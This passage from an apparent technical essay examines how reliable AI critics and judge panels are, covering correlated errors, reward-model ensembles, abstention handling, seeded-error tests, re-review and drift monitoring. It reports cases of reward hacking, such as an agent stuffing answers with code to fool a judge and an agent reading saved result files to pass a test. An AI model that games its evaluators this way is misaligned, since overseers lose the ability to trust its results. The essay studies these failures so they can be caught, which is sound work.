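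The researchers often disagreed. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterwards for judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. They estimated this by drawing scores at random from researchers who hadn't taken part in the discussion behind each label, and checking how often those scores favoured the same proposal as the label. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

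The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the test can't rank the models reliably, but these scores suggest that a model can be very good at carrying out tasks and still judge research proposals poorly.

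Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, choosing correctly 69% of the time. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in these cases models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. This is a concern for a pipeline that generates several proposals for one question and has a model choose among them.

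The experts' preferences are also an imperfect standard, because the benchmark doesn't include the results of carrying out the proposals. A model that disagrees with the experts could sometimes be right. But a score near 50% isn't evidence of good judgment, so a developer who wants to rely on that possibility needs some other evidence.

### After a wrong approval

When a reviewer approves faulty code, the product's users end up testing it. Some bugs stay hidden, but many cause a crash or a complaint within days, and an engineer can usually restore the old version quickly. The failure also leaves a record, which the Claude Code team uses to test later versions of its reviewer.

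A weak paper may never face a comparable test. Someone has to repeat the experiment or try to build on the result, which can take months and may earn little credit. Meanwhile, other researchers may cite the paper, and retracting it doesn't undo the work they based on it. Some research is an exception, such as a mathematical proof that a program can check.

Wrong rejections are even harder to find in research than in code. A programmer whose sound change is rejected can usually contest the decision by running the code, but when a model rejects a good research proposal, nobody does the experiment that would have shown its value. To find out whether a model chose its projects well, a laboratory would have to carry out some of the rejected proposals as well as the chosen ones.

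## Why several critics count for fewer than their number

A team that doesn't trust a single critic can ask several and accept an output only when they all approve it. Different models often make the same mistakes, so extra critics catch fewer errors than they would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two critics that each approve 20% of wrong outputs would both approve only 4% of them, and a third like them would cut the figure to 0.8%.

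### Two critics with shared mistakes

The correlation φ between two critics' errors measures how much more often they approve the same wrong output than chance would predict. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always give the same verdict. If each critic approves a share *f* of wrong outputs, then:

φ = (share approved by both − *f*²) / (*f*(1 − *f*))

Rearranging this gives the share of wrong outputs that both critics approve:

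share approved by both = *f*² + φ*f*(1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.20 and φ at 0.39, both critics approve 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or 10.2%, of wrong outputs. The second critic stops about half of the wrong outputs that the first one approves, compared with four fifths if their errors were independent.

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli's judges chose among labels instead of approving or rejecting, so the figure covers all their errors. The correlation between wrong approvals alone could be higher or lower, so 10.2% is only an illustration.

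### The effective number of votes

Averaging the verdicts of *k* independent critics divides the random variation in a single verdict by *k*. If every pair of critics has a correlation of φ, averaging divides it by a smaller number, called the effective number of votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

| Critics | φ = 0 | φ = 0.20 | φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
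| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 |

As the number of critics grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ. At a correlation of φ = 0.39, a thousand critics would provide less information than three independent ones.

Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The nine judges counted for about 2.2 independent votes. Their most common answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. In a simulation where the judges had similar error rates but independent errors, the panel was right about 94% of the time.

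Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong in only about one in 5,000 cases.

Ambiguity in some of the sentence pairs doesn't explain most of the correlation, though it meant a judge could be "wrong" just by siding with a minority of the annotators. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other data sets, including one where judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. The best single judge beat the panel on all three.

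Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Kohli didn't test panels that use only one model, like the Claude agents that review Claude Code. Errors within those panels are probably even more correlated.

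### Newer judges

Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025, but more recent experiments had similar results. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges decide whether 3,241 short programs were correct. The average correlation between their errors was 0.28, so the seven judges counted for about 2.6 effective votes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether critics built in different ways make different mistakes. They compared three ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They selected 84 of the errors that one decision model, Jev, had been most confident about. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on those questions, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the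 other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

These three language models were among their companies' cheaper models, but more expensive models repeated Jev's errors almost as often. A panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member's verdicts.

Most of the 84 questions required a rating on a scale, such as a score for the quality of an essay. Human raters had often disagreed about them too, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Disagreement can't explain all of them, because the models also repeated errors on questions where the human raters were unanimous.

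### Why errors converge as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain seem to become more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

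Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If a question's official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right one, and the benchmark will count it as a shared mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. When they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. Their measure of similarity corrects for chance, because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance.

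A critic's similarity to the generator also affects its judgments. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without giving them an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

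Kim and colleagues showed one way this can happen by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Weaker models got undeserved credit when they shared that model's mistakes, especially if they came from the same company. Stronger models also lost marks when they were right and the key was wrong. A critic from another company may therefore still overrate the generator's answers, and may do so more as both models improve.

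### A precedent from software engineering

Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several programmers write the same program separately and using the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random tests.

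Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had worked separately, but about half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, some students handled an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Language models may share mistakes for similar reasons, since developers test them on many of the same benchmarks and fix the errors they find.

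### Any, majority or unanimity

A panel's effect also depends on how it combines its critics' verdicts. Suppose three critics each approve 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. On a random 39% of outputs they all give the same verdict, and on the rest they vote independently, so every pair has a correlation of 0.39. The table compares three rules for accepting an output.

| Rule | Wrong outputs approved, independent critics | Wrong outputs approved, φ = 0.39 | Correct outputs rejected, independent critics | Correct outputs rejected, φ = 0.39 |
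|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Any of three approves | 48.8% | 37.6% | under 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Majority approves | 10.4% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| All three approve | 0.8% | 8.3% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

Correlation between critics hurts most when every critic must approve an output, and there it raises wrong approvals tenfold. Adding critics can't bring the rate of wrong approvals below 7.8%, because all the critics approve the same wrong outputs that often. Each added critic would also make the group reject more correct work.

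A majority vote produces fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections than a single critic, even though the critics' errors are correlated. Requiring unanimous approval may still be better when a wrong approval would do serious harm. Accepting an output that at least one critic approves makes sense when good outputs are rare and experts will examine everything that passes.

Majority voting has a limit that doesn't depend on the correlation. In a panel of seven, replacing one vote can change the decision only if the vote was 4–3. Shu's panel made 569 mistakes, and in 370 of them at least five judges were wrong, so replacing one vote could not have corrected the decision.

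Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each problem's tests. Accuracy on the 4–3 votes rose by about 11 percentage points. The effective number of votes hardly changed, so it did not reflect this gain. When the test result always replaced a judge from the majority side, overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

The partial tests alone were 87.6% accurate, so combining them with the panel lowered accuracy. The tests had an advantage because they came from the same test suites that defined which programs were correct. The result still shows that the effective number of votes can miss an improvement in close cases, because it averages over all cases.

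### Reward-model ensembles

In 2023, researchers tried to prevent overoptimisation by training against several reward models instead of one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

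- the average score
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest reward model score or penalizing disagreement between the models kept true quality from falling. Averaging the scores did not prevent the fall when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, because one model's large mistake can still raise the average.

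In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model stopped it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality noticeably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results using real human preferences. They tested one ensemble in which all five reward models started from the same pretrained model, and another in which they pretrained each model separately with a different random seed. When the reward models selected summaries of online posts, the separately pretrained ensemble's choices beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

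Neither kind of ensemble ended overoptimisation, because all its members shared some preferences. A chatbot trained against the separately pretrained group began to format about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers.

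Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models' scores differ usefully on answers like those in their training data, but err in the same direction on other answers. Training then moves the generator towards answers that all the models score too highly. The lowest-score rule can't help in those cases, and in these experiments it generally did worse than the other rules.

Later researchers looked for ensembles that need less computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions designs that save computing power by having several small scoring components share one large model. But the components then also share their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences in pretraining helped most.

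### The case for panels

The best single judge is a demanding comparison, because a team usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best. Kohli notes that an earlier paper in favour of panels, by Verga and colleagues (2024), compared them with the average judge. Kohli's own panel beat the average of its nine members, who were right 67.5% of the time, by 4.5 points. A team with no way to measure its critics may reasonably prefer a panel to a single critic chosen at random.

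Kohli tested three methods that use more information than a majority vote, and none reliably corrected for the judges' shared errors. The first weighted judges by their accuracy, and the second was a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. The third used the correlations between judges to choose the weights. It closed about a fifth of the gap on one data set but did worse than a majority vote on another.

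Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) had more success in *CARE*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their method assumes that judges' scores reflect true quality and other influences shared by many judges, such as a bias towards long answers. It looks for signs of all these influences in how the scores vary together, without needing any correct answers. It then treats the strongest influence as quality and gives more weight to the judges whose scores follow it most closely.

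Zhao and colleagues tested the method with 11 to 20 open models as judges. On six data sets of numerical ratings, it had a lower error than both averaging and majority voting. The largest reduction was 26.8% relative to majority voting. Averaging was already much better than voting on that data set, so the reduction relative to averaging was about 9%.

On six other data sets, where judges chose between two labels or two answers, the same version of the method did worse than a majority vote on three. A second version, designed for such data, beat the majority on all six. It also helped against meaningless answers that fool judges. A majority of the judges accepted the phrase "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, and the method reduced this to zero. It still accepted some other phrases more than a third of the time.

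The method assumes that quality is the strongest influence the critics share. If length affects every critic's scores more than quality does, the method could treat length as quality and give too much weight to the wrong critics. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when such a bias seems possible. The critics they tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Kohli argues that such methods can't overcome the shared errors of frontier models but didn't test this one. The method can correct for a shared bias, but no weighting can reveal a mistake that none of the critics detected.

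### A panel that could not approve anything

Using several critics also gives a pipeline new ways to fail. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system to search for a proof in coding theory. In the problem, two people exchange bits so that one can learn the other's message, while an adversary erases some of the bits. Earlier researchers had designed a code that survives the erasure of 3/5 of the communication and proved that none can survive 2/3, but the exact limit is unknown. The system wrote informal proofs that no program could check, so language models had to judge them.

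Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in turn to write the proofs. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. All three models reviewed each attempt presented as a complete proof, and the system would accept it only if all three approved. The system rejected all twelve attempts that reached this stage.

In 10 of the 12 cases, the Claude critic gave no judgment. Eight times the software could not read its response, and twice the request failed. The software recorded each abstention as a rejection. Refusing to pass an unchecked proof and requiring unanimity were each sensible, but together they meant those 10 attempts would have failed even if they were correct. The system raised no alert, and its records looked the same as if three critics had read and rejected each proof.

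Recording abstentions as rejections also distorts a critic's measured error rates. Suppose a critic that approves 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones responds in only 2 of every 12 cases. It will appear to approve only 16% of correct outputs and 3% of wrong ones. A team that worries only about wrong approvals might think the critic had improved. In a revision loop, the generator may rewrite correct work to answer an objection that no critic made. In reinforcement learning, correct answers would lose their reward.

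Xu and colleagues suggest storing abstentions separately and reporting an error whenever a panel's result includes one. Ignoring the missing critic would also be risky. In the example with three correlated critics, it would raise wrong approvals from 8.3% to 10.2%. In Xu and colleagues' runs it would have changed nothing, since GPT-5.4 rejected all 12 attempts.

Gemini approved three of the attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected. All three claimed that the limit was exactly 2/3, and Gemini described them as rigorous solutions to the open problem. With Gemini as the only critic, the system would have announced a solution three times.

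Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models as critics provided important protection. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited: they studied one problem and 12 attempts, and no expert judged the three disputed proofs. Gemini had written 10 of the 12 attempts, so it must have approved at least one of its own. A second review by Gemini, or a single review by any model that hadn't written the proof, might have blocked the same proofs.

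The critics' comments caused another problem. The system kept a library of lemmas (small proven results) for later attempts to use, and it extracted them from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. In one review, a critic pointed out that balancing two quantities in a faulty proof gives 4/9, not 5/8. The system stored this correction as an established result, without indicating that it came from a refutation.

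When the proof-writing models consulted the library, 174 of the 1,469 answers they received cited at least one lemma taken from a review. Most of those 174 went to the GPT-5.4 run, which had produced no reviews, so the separate runs were sharing material that no critic had approved. The other 69 lemmas also came from unapproved attempts. Xu and colleagues did not test whether any of the lemmas caused errors in later proofs.

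## How to measure a critic in use

Logging abstentions separately from rejections would have exposed the fault in Xu and colleagues' proof search after the first few attempts. Other failures take more work to find. A team can start with the records its pipeline already produces, then plant known mistakes, and then pay people to review real outputs again.

### Logs

A useful log entry includes the task type, the revision round, the critic's full reply, and the versions of the generator, the critic and their prompts. It also records whether the critic approved, rejected or abstained. If the software can't read the reply, it should never guess the decision. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing the share of invalid replies alongside a critic's error rates.

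Breaking the acceptance rate down by task type can explain a change in the overall rate. Suppose a critic approves 90% of documentation changes and 50% of database changes. If documentation grows from half of the changes to three quarters, the overall rate rises from 70% to 80%, although neither the generator nor the critic has changed.

Netflix uses language-model judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. When a judge rejects an explanation, the generator receives the reason and tries again, up to three times, before the system drops the explanation. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats a lasting fall in the first-attempt pass rate as a sign that the generator has got worse, not that the judge has drifted. But a stricter judge would also lower that rate, so the log alone isn't enough to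 tell whether the generator or the judge changed.

Teams can also watch what happens after approval with little extra work. The Claude Code team tracks how many people approve each change and how long changes wait for them, and it checks that reverts and incidents don't rise. Osmani, Lunt and Wang explain that a rise in either would mean the team had only moved human effort from reviewing code to repairing damage.

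Logs can show missing replies, sudden changes after an update, and tasks that pass only after many rounds. But if nobody later notices that an approval was wrong, the error can't be found from the logs alone, because the critic's verdict is their only information about correctness.

### Seeded errors and known-good controls

A team can measure wrong approvals directly by placing outputs with known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the normal ones and counting how many the critic approves. The team also needs controls, outputs it knows are correct, because a critic that rejects everything will catch every seeded error. If the critic approves 3 of 100 seeded errors and 95 of 100 controls, its false acceptance rate is 3%, its true acceptance rate is 95%, and *J* is 0.92 on this material.

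Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty. With 3 misses in 100, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%. A perfect result doesn't prove a rate of zero either. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that the critic approves none of *n* seeded errors is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If a critic misses a fraction *f* of errors, the chance that it catches all of *n* seeded errors is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so after a test with no misses, 3/*n* is the upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence. A critic with no misses in 100 seeded errors could still have a miss rate of up to 3%, and a team needs 300 seeded errors without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% between two periods, a team needs about 290 seeded errors in each period.

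Software engineers have used this method since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills at IBM proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones remained. Suppose testers find 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones. If they find real errors at the same rate, the program had 50 real errors, and 10 remain. But if the planted errors were easier to find and the testers found only half of the real ones, the program had 80 real errors, and 40 remain.

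Airports test human inspectors in a similar way. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag. If the inspector flags the object, the machine shows a message that it was a test. Otherwise, the machine records a miss. Real weapons are so rare that an airport could hardly measure its inspectors without these images. The results are less useful if inspectors learn to recognise the added images, or if the added objects look different from real ones in a bag.

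A model critic doesn't remember earlier tests unless someone trains it or tunes its prompt on them. It may still recognise a test if the seeded outputs have unusual formatting or arrive by a different route, so they should go through the same software as real work. That software also has to withdraw every seeded error the critic approves, or the test will put a mistake into the product.

Some seeds are very easy to make. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models accepted single symbols and generic opening phrases as correct answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these tricks 80.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. If a critic is used in training, Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure can help a team decide which tricks matter most.

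A seed can also test whether answers have leaked to the generator. Wahi describes a contract-review test with 47 cases, one of which accidentally required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would do that, yet some runs passed all 47 cases because the agent had found the expected answers in saved result files. Without access to files, it passed 68% of the cases. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

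### Why planted errors are often too easy

When someone changes one line of a correct solution, the rest still reflects the right answer, so the critic can spot the contradiction. But a generator's own mistakes are often consistent with the rest of its answer, as in the table tennis problem.

The strict maths reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, but Gupta and Joshi note that the researchers had made those answers by corrupting correct ones. The model may therefore accept a larger share of the mistakes a generator makes naturally.

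Having the generator write a new ending from the planted mistake removes the easiest contradictions, which are those between the mistake and the original ending. Someone then has to check that the result is still wrong, because the generator may correct the mistake.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic on both altered and natural outputs. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as rescheduling a meeting after a friend replies. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence written by a person. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges whether the wording of a message is acceptable.

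The researchers altered the correct sequences in ways that either kept them correct or made them wrong, and checked whether the verifier's verdicts matched. They found these tests useful for rapid development but warn that they catch only behaviour somebody anticipated. The altered sequences also may not resemble anything an agent would do.

They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The table compares the verifier with a language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. The last column is an approximate calculation from the published figures.

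| Critic | Agreement with people | Successful attempts approved | Approved attempts that were successful | Failed attempts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 83% | 53% | about a third |
| Gaia2 verifier | 98% | 95% | 99% | under 1% |

Even testing a critic on natural outputs has a limit, because training can produce new kinds of output. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code. These answers contained no useful information, but they overwhelmed the language model that judged the wording, and it approved them. Altering correct sequences would be very unlikely to produce such answers. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on style.

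### Scoring reviewers on past incidents

Past failures make more realistic seeds because a generator actually produced them and a critic missed them. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score. paddo's own process has no such test, so paddo can't tell whether Grok, as a second reviewer, adds anything useful to Codex.

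To build a test case, a team restores the code as it stood before the review and removes the later fix and any discussion of it. The repaired version is a good control. A critic that rejects the faulty version and approves the repaired one has responded to the bug itself, but one that rejects both may be rejecting that part of the code whether or not it contains the bug. If the fix is public, it may be in the critic's training data, so recent or private incidents are better.

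A test of a new critic on bugs the old one missed should also rerun the old one. Suppose the old critic misses a random 30% of bugs each time it runs, and the test consists of 100 bugs it missed. If run again, it will catch about 70 of them. A new critic that also catches 70 is no better, although it seems to have fixed 70 of the old one's failures.

Recorded incidents include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so a critic tuned on them may get better at preventing crashes without getting better at finding silent errors. Repeated tuning can also overfit the critic to the test cases.

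### A judge that did well on its tuning set

Wahi's code-quality judge shows how large this second effect can be. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and Wahi tuned it on 15 directories that senior engineers had scored. After tuning, it matched their exact scores 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 directories. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

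Fifteen cases would have been too few even without tuning, since 12 matches out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%. The comparison is flawed, though, because engineers scored only the original 15 directories. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a model that Wahi had tuned to agree with the engineers, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be that model's.

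Wahi tried six versions of the judge on the full set. Tighter definitions, caps on scores and extra checking instructions left agreement between 43% and 46%. Asking for the reasons before the score raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of three directories over the first version. Picking the best of six versions by their results on the same 54 directories also makes the chosen version look slightly better than it is.

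The usual protection is to set aside cases that nobody uses for tuning. In Wahi's largest test, an optimised prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 reserved ones. Wahi considers this the project's only result strong enough to support a claim of general improvement, but a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases means that only two more cases passed. Most of the other tests reserved between four and eight cases, too few to reveal much besides a severe failure.

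### Blind re-review

Planted errors test a critic only on the kinds of mistake a team has already thought of or encountered. To find other kinds, the team can have people re-review random samples of accepted and rejected outputs, mixed together so that the reviewers can't guess the critic's verdict.

Hiding the critic's reasons from reviewers matters because those reasons can be persuasive. In one of Wahi's examples, a software library contained working passwords and discarded every error message without recording it. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. A reviewer who read that explanation first might be more lenient about the same code.

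If reviewers find 10 mistakes in a random sample of 200 accepted outputs, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. Random sampling is poor at finding rare, serious flaws. If one accepted output in 1,000 has a serious security flaw, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. To find more of them, a team can sample risky work more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

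Netflix had people rate about 300 explanations each week during its trials. The sample was weighted towards newer titles and included explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority rating became the reference label. Kong and colleagues don't say whether the raters could see the judge's verdict.

The judge's pass mark depended on the raters' scores. The judge triggered an alert if it scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure. This makes allowance for weeks with difficult cases, but it also lets a poor judge pass when the raters disagree. If three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75% of bad explanations, the average is 85% and the standard deviation is 10 points, so a judge that catches 65% would pass. The judge never triggered an alert during a five-week test.

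The raters still found problems that these measures missed. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing. Others compared stand-up comedians who had the same tags but worked in very different cultural settings. Raising the agreement score would not have fixed these problems, because the rubric had no criteria for them.

Reviewers should record their reasons as well as their verdicts. A critic can correctly reject an output for the wrong reason. This counts as a success in the error rates, but it leads the generator to fix the wrong thing. Kong and colleagues used a second model to compare the judge's reasons with people's. On 300 pairs of reasons, that model agreed with human raters 98.6% of the time about whether the reasons in a pair matched.

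The reference labels need checking too. One of Wahi's pipelines used software to turn reviewers' feedback into labels. The software marked a contract clause as acceptable whenever it couldn't find a certain phrase, even if the reviewer had described a violation. When an agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge followed the faulty label and marked the answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

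### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A single re-review can't show how many mistakes the reviewer overlooked. With two independent reviewers, a team can estimate that number from the overlap between their findings, the way ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 of them are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, 30 is half of the total, so there are 60:

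estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed about 10. Chance alone could move the estimated total of 60 by about 10 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If there were another 40 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts of 40, 30 and 20 would be the same. The estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100, and the reviewers would have missed 50.

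The estimate is also too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 60 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 38 errors, about 26 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of 55 instead of 100. Two language models with correlated mistakes will tend to produce a similar underestimate, so their estimate is best read as a minimum. Pairing a model with a person, or with a program that tests the output, should reduce the problem.

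Other mistakes raise the estimate. False alarms increase each reviewer's count without adding much to the overlap, so a team should count only confirmed errors. Both reviewers also have to examine the same version. If the author fixes the errors the first reviewer found before the second review begins, the overlap disappears and the formula is useless. This can easily happen in a process like paddo's, where Claude reviews a change first and another model follows.

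### Drift and trends

All of these measurements go out of date when a supplier replaces the model behind a critic or a developer edits its prompt. Froger and colleagues wrote their verifier's prompts for a Llama model. When they ran the same prompts on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, the verifier wrongly rejected 11% of successful attempts instead of 5%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the re-scoring of old outputs into a continuous test for such changes. Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside a fixed group of human-scored outputs, called anchors. The current judge scores one anchor after every few new outputs, and the team watches for a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.

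A team that watches for a shift by testing again after each new score has many chances to raise a false alarm. In Li's experiments, repeating a standard test at the 5% level in this way gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one data set and 67% on another.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has drifted. If the judge hasn't drifted, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 units, however long the game lasts. There are ten gamblers, one betting on higher scores and one on lower scores for each of the five scoring criteria. An alarm that goes off when any of them reaches 100 units therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever going off by mistake.

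Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gives slightly higher scores. The switch changed average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor scored for every five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each data set.

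A stricter judge is more confusing because it makes a sound product look worse. Li therefore also monitored the scores of new outputs, and blamed the judge if the anchor alarm came before the product alarm or within 300 outputs after it. This rule identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all the runs on summaries.

But a critic can become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that this can happen when users' behaviour, company policies or the mix of cases changes. It can also happen when the generator gets stronger, because its mistakes tend to be subtler. Anchors can't detect any of this because they are old outputs, so the seeded errors and re-review samples have to come from the generator's current output. The team should also keep the older cases, since a prompt revised to fix new failures may break cases it used to handle.

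When a generator is learning from the critic, the most informative warning sign is a rising acceptance rate while a reference check stays flat or falls. If the anchors are also steady, the likely cause is critic capture. In one majority-vote training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. For rubric-based training, Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and self-internalization gap can be plotted alongside the acceptance rate.

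A flat line can also mean that the sample is too small to show an improvement. If the reference check has the same weakness as the critic, both lines will rise, as they did when Liu and colleagues' generator learned to fool both its training judge and the gold standard.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company uses one model to draft answers to customers' technical questions and another to accept or reject them. Each week, an optimiser rewrites the drafting model's prompt to raise the acceptance rate. Over three months the rate rises from 70% to 90%, and the company wants to know why.

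The logs rule out several explanations for the rise. The mix of questions is the same, abstentions have stayed at 1%, and both rates count first drafts only. The increase was gradual, with no jump on the day of a software update.

The team then gives the critic 300 answers from the first month again. It approves 212, compared with 210 the first time, so it has not become more lenient. The team also repeats a first-month test with 100 seeded errors. The critic approves 11 of them, down from 12, which seems reassuring.

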